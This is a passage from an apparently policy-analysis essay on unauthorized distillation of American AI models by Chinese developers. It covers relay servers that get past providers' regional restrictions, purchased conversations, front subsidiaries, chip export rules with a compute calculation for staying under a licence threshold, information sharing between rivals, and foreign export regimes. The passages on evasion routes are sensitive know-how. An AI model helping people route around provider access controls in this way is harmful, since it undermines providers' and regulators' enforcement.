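Resellers have built a large market in access that gets past the providers' regional restrictions. They use transfer stations, which are servers that pool accounts held with American providers and give the reseller's customers keys to use them, so the provider sees the server's address instead of the customer's. The security company Team Cymru has found more than 80,000 of these servers, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026).

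The relays would be hard to close one by one. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 hosting networks, and no network held more than about 11% of them. Most ran sub2api, a free program on GitHub that other developers have copied more than 8,000 times. Anyone who loses a relay can rent another server and reinstall the program.

Some businesses in the trade are visible, however. The program's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access to models, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell accounts. Part of the network is also within reach of American courts. Team Cymru studied 304 relays at a few hosting companies in the United States and found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to them.

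None of this shows how much of the traffic was distillation. Seventeen of the relays sent requests straight to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Team Cymru considers the volume consistent with automated querying but could not read the prompts or answers. Ordinary use of a coding agent would produce a similar imbalance, because the agent resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the download was all plain text at four bytes per token, it came to about 350 million tokens, or 0.5% of the 70 billion estimated earlier for MiniMax's campaign. Even so, just these 17 relays would have carried more than twice the largest dataset in the 2023 imitation study.

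### Answers without an account

A distiller doesn't have to send any queries if it can buy other people's conversations. A relay operator is well placed to sell them, since every prompt and answer passes through its server. sub2api includes a feature for auditing prompts. The provider would see genuine traffic from thousands of unrelated people asking about their own work. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls such purchases "an elusive vector". Purchased conversations may be less useful than planned queries, because the buyer can't choose the questions, but a large enough collection would let it select the best ones.

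The Hangzhou laboratory could also set up a subsidiary in Singapore, open an account in the subsidiary's real name, and send the model's answers back to China. Anthropic was already refusing to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in February 2026. Enforcing this requires finding out who ultimately owns a customer, and a founder can hide that behind a nominee or keep the Chinese stake just below the ownership limit. BIS adopted a rule in 2025 that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, but then paused it until November 2026.

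Providers can do least about leaks from models with published weights. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so Moonshot could run it on its own computers without an account. Including it in a list of "malicious" distillation makes little sense unless Moonshot did something else wrong.

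Chinese models can pass on abilities in the same way. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, another developer could train on its answers without contacting Anthropic or Moonshot. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that Chinese laboratories were adopting one another's distilled capabilities through published weights and techniques. It also found that controls on named companies could not easily cover this practice.

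Second-hand distillation limits how much any control on American providers can achieve. Fable 5 scores 163 on the Epoch AI index that SCSP uses, and Kimi K3 scores 158. A laboratory that lost all access to American models could still use Kimi K3 as a teacher, which is only five points behind overall, though further behind in particular subjects. A control might delay the laboratory's access to the newest abilities by some months, until an open-weight student model has them.

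### Is a hosted model a chokepoint?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. An inspector can match a machine's serial number to a licence and visit the factory where it is supposed to be, but a hosted model has no inventory or site to inspect. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and an American can forward a model's answers to anyone.

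The June 2026 shutdown is the best counterargument. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide. No government could recall a controlled machine from every foreign factory that quickly. A provider can also change what every customer receives, as Anthropic did when it restricted edited conversations.

A provider has almost complete control over whether a model is available, but much less over who uses it. A licence for foreign access requires control over users, which Anthropic did not have in June. Hosting is therefore a good place to enforce a control in an emergency, but routine licensing enforced there would leak.

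### Chips as a substitute

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that regulates the supply of chips to data centres serving Chinese companies. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a centre will serve such companies on a large scale. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Because the rule regulates chips, BIS did not have to decide whether remote access is an export.

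Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's full effect may not appear before mid-February 2027. The rule also removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights, so even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would need another basis for covering a hosted model.

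Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrain distillation, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This applies mainly to training. A distiller needs few chips of its own to collect answers, because the provider's chips generate them. It needs many more to train a large student, and more again for the reinforcement learning that follows.

The rule's threshold shows how much distillation could continue. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them. The s1 team needed 16 for less than half an hour. The earlier estimate for training a student of Kimi K3's size on 70 billion tokens was 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second at most, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for real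 training:

1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.9 million seconds ≈ 46 days

A laboratory could therefore do the fine-tuning in about six and a half weeks without crossing the threshold, provided the chips had enough memory and fast connections. The rule would affect pretraining and long reinforcement learning runs much more, which is consistent with the delays that sources expect at Moonshot and Z.ai.

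Engineers can also respond to a shortage by making smaller models. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times.

### Sharing warnings between rivals

Some providers already share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

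According to Just Security, narrow exchanges, such as lists of fraudulent accounts and descriptions of new techniques, would probably be lawful. Courts would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition, but cautious company lawyers may not want to risk a case. The Law Reform Institute has therefore asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Congress turned that policy into a statutory protection in 2015 and could do the same for AI security.

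The protection would need limits. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that an address belongs to a relay, OpenAI can investigate and decide for itself. An agreement between them never to serve a start-up looks more like a boycott, which antitrust law treats much more harshly. A wrongly accused start-up could lose access to every leading model at once and might never learn why.

SIIA argued in 2024 that the Stored Communications Act prevents cloud companies from giving the government customers' names and payment details without legal process. But the Act lets a company disclose records to protect its own rights or property, so a provider reporting fraud against itself probably has more freedom to share records than a cloud company that must report on all its foreign customers.

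### European, British and Japanese rules

Other governments also control intangible transfers, but their rules have much the same gap. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, it is an export to send listed technology outside the EU electronically or to make it available electronically to someone there. The provision on making technology available is broader than the American position that potential access alone is not a release. A French company that put controlled turbine drawings on a server open to customers in China could need a licence before anyone downloaded them.

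The EU regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge by electronic means. The requirement applies only when the assistance is connected with listed items and the provider knows, or the authorities have told it, that the items may serve certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country. So although what a model does sounds like technical assistance, ten million answers about programming would not normally qualify.

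Britain also requires a licence to send listed technology electronically to other countries. It has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so transfers inside Britain need a licence mainly when the sender knows, or officials have warned, that someone may use the technology abroad for weapons of mass destruction.

Japan comes closer to the American approach. Its foreign exchange law covers transfers of listed technology to non-residents, even inside Japan. Since May 2022, it has also covered transfers to some residents under strong foreign influence, such as a researcher paid by a foreign government. A test based on influence would suit distillation better than one based on nationality, because it could cover a Singaporean engineer who collects answers for the Hangzhou laboratory without covering a Chinese student who works only for a Japanese university.

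All three systems draw heavily on the Wassenaar list, which has no entry for AI models or their weights. It includes "neural computers", but these are hardware. It also covers some technology for intrusion software, so a particular answer about hacking might fall under it. China isn't a Wassenaar member, and adding models to the list would be difficult because the 42 members include Russia and decide by consensus.

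In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a report carried by AsiaOne. Deploying a restricted model overseas would need approval, but letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API would not. The ministry said it wanted most AI technology to remain freely exportable. An obvious commercial reason for the exception is that Chinese companies sell API access abroad. The exception also fits the view that a customer who receives answers has not received the model. If it survives in the final rules, American developers could distil hosted Chinese models without breaking Chinese export law, though they might still break the provider's terms of service.

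### Allies and countermeasures

The United States needs other governments' help because many of the relays and data centres are on their territory. Those governments can inspect a data centre, demand a company's ownership records or prosecute a reseller, none of which an American provider can do. The State Department's April warning to foreign governments was a start, and H.R. 8283 would require a diplomatic strategy on detection and prevention.

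The chip rule applies more pressure. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. The Business Times reports that Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about firms on American blacklists, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Allies may be less willing to help control access to models because the June order cut off their citizens too. The R Street Institute warns that the order gave other countries a reason to build their own AI or find other partners. A government that relies on cheap Chinese open-weight models would also have little interest in slowing the companies that make them.

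In September, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That comparison is fair where the models were published for anyone to use, but it doesn't address the complaint about false accounts.

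The threat seems to matter most for large companies. In June, the administration held off listing DeepSeek and also spared more than 100 other Chinese firms, as Stan reported. But in October, the State Department sanctioned five lesser-known Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). One of them was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Ding's company seed money.

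The MiraclePlus case shows that sanctions for trade secret theft can apply to a backer as well as the company accused of benefiting. IAPS thinks the 2022 statute could also apply to proxy sellers, because it covers anyone who provided significant technological support for the theft. But the trade secret in Ding's case was much easier to identify than one in an API's answers would be.

Washington has also tried to reduce demand for Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes an October order for American civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The order is easy to enforce and requires no proof of distillation, but it affects only one group of customers. Blocking sanctions would go further, but Just Security warns that they would raise hard questions for American companies whose products already run on Chinese open-weight models.

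### Five designs compared

The acceptable burden of a control depends partly on how much distillation contributes. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to assess that contribution before they add restrictions. The ratings below are rough judgements about unauthorized distillation by Chinese developers. The rating for access licensing assumes that Congress or BIS has first settled the legal basis.

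| Design | Reach | Leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access licensing | Wide: any foreign user of an American hosted model | High: false names, relays, bought conversations and open-weight teachers | Low if it covers only named companies, very high if it covers all foreigners |
| Identity checks | Moderate: whoever opens an account | High: hired account holders and hidden owners | Low for flagged accounts, high for everyone; hardest on students and start-ups |
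| Volume limits | Narrow: unusually busy accounts | High: operators spread queries over more accounts | Low if generous, high for programmers if strict |
| Conduct-based sanctions | Moderate: named laboratories, their backers and resellers | Moderate: new front companies, and answers already collected | Moderate: gathering proof, screening customers and Chinese retaliation |
| Chip controls | Moderate: training large students, but hardly the collection of answers | Moderate: runs below the threshold, Chinese chips and smaller models | High: lost business for chip makers and foreign data centres |
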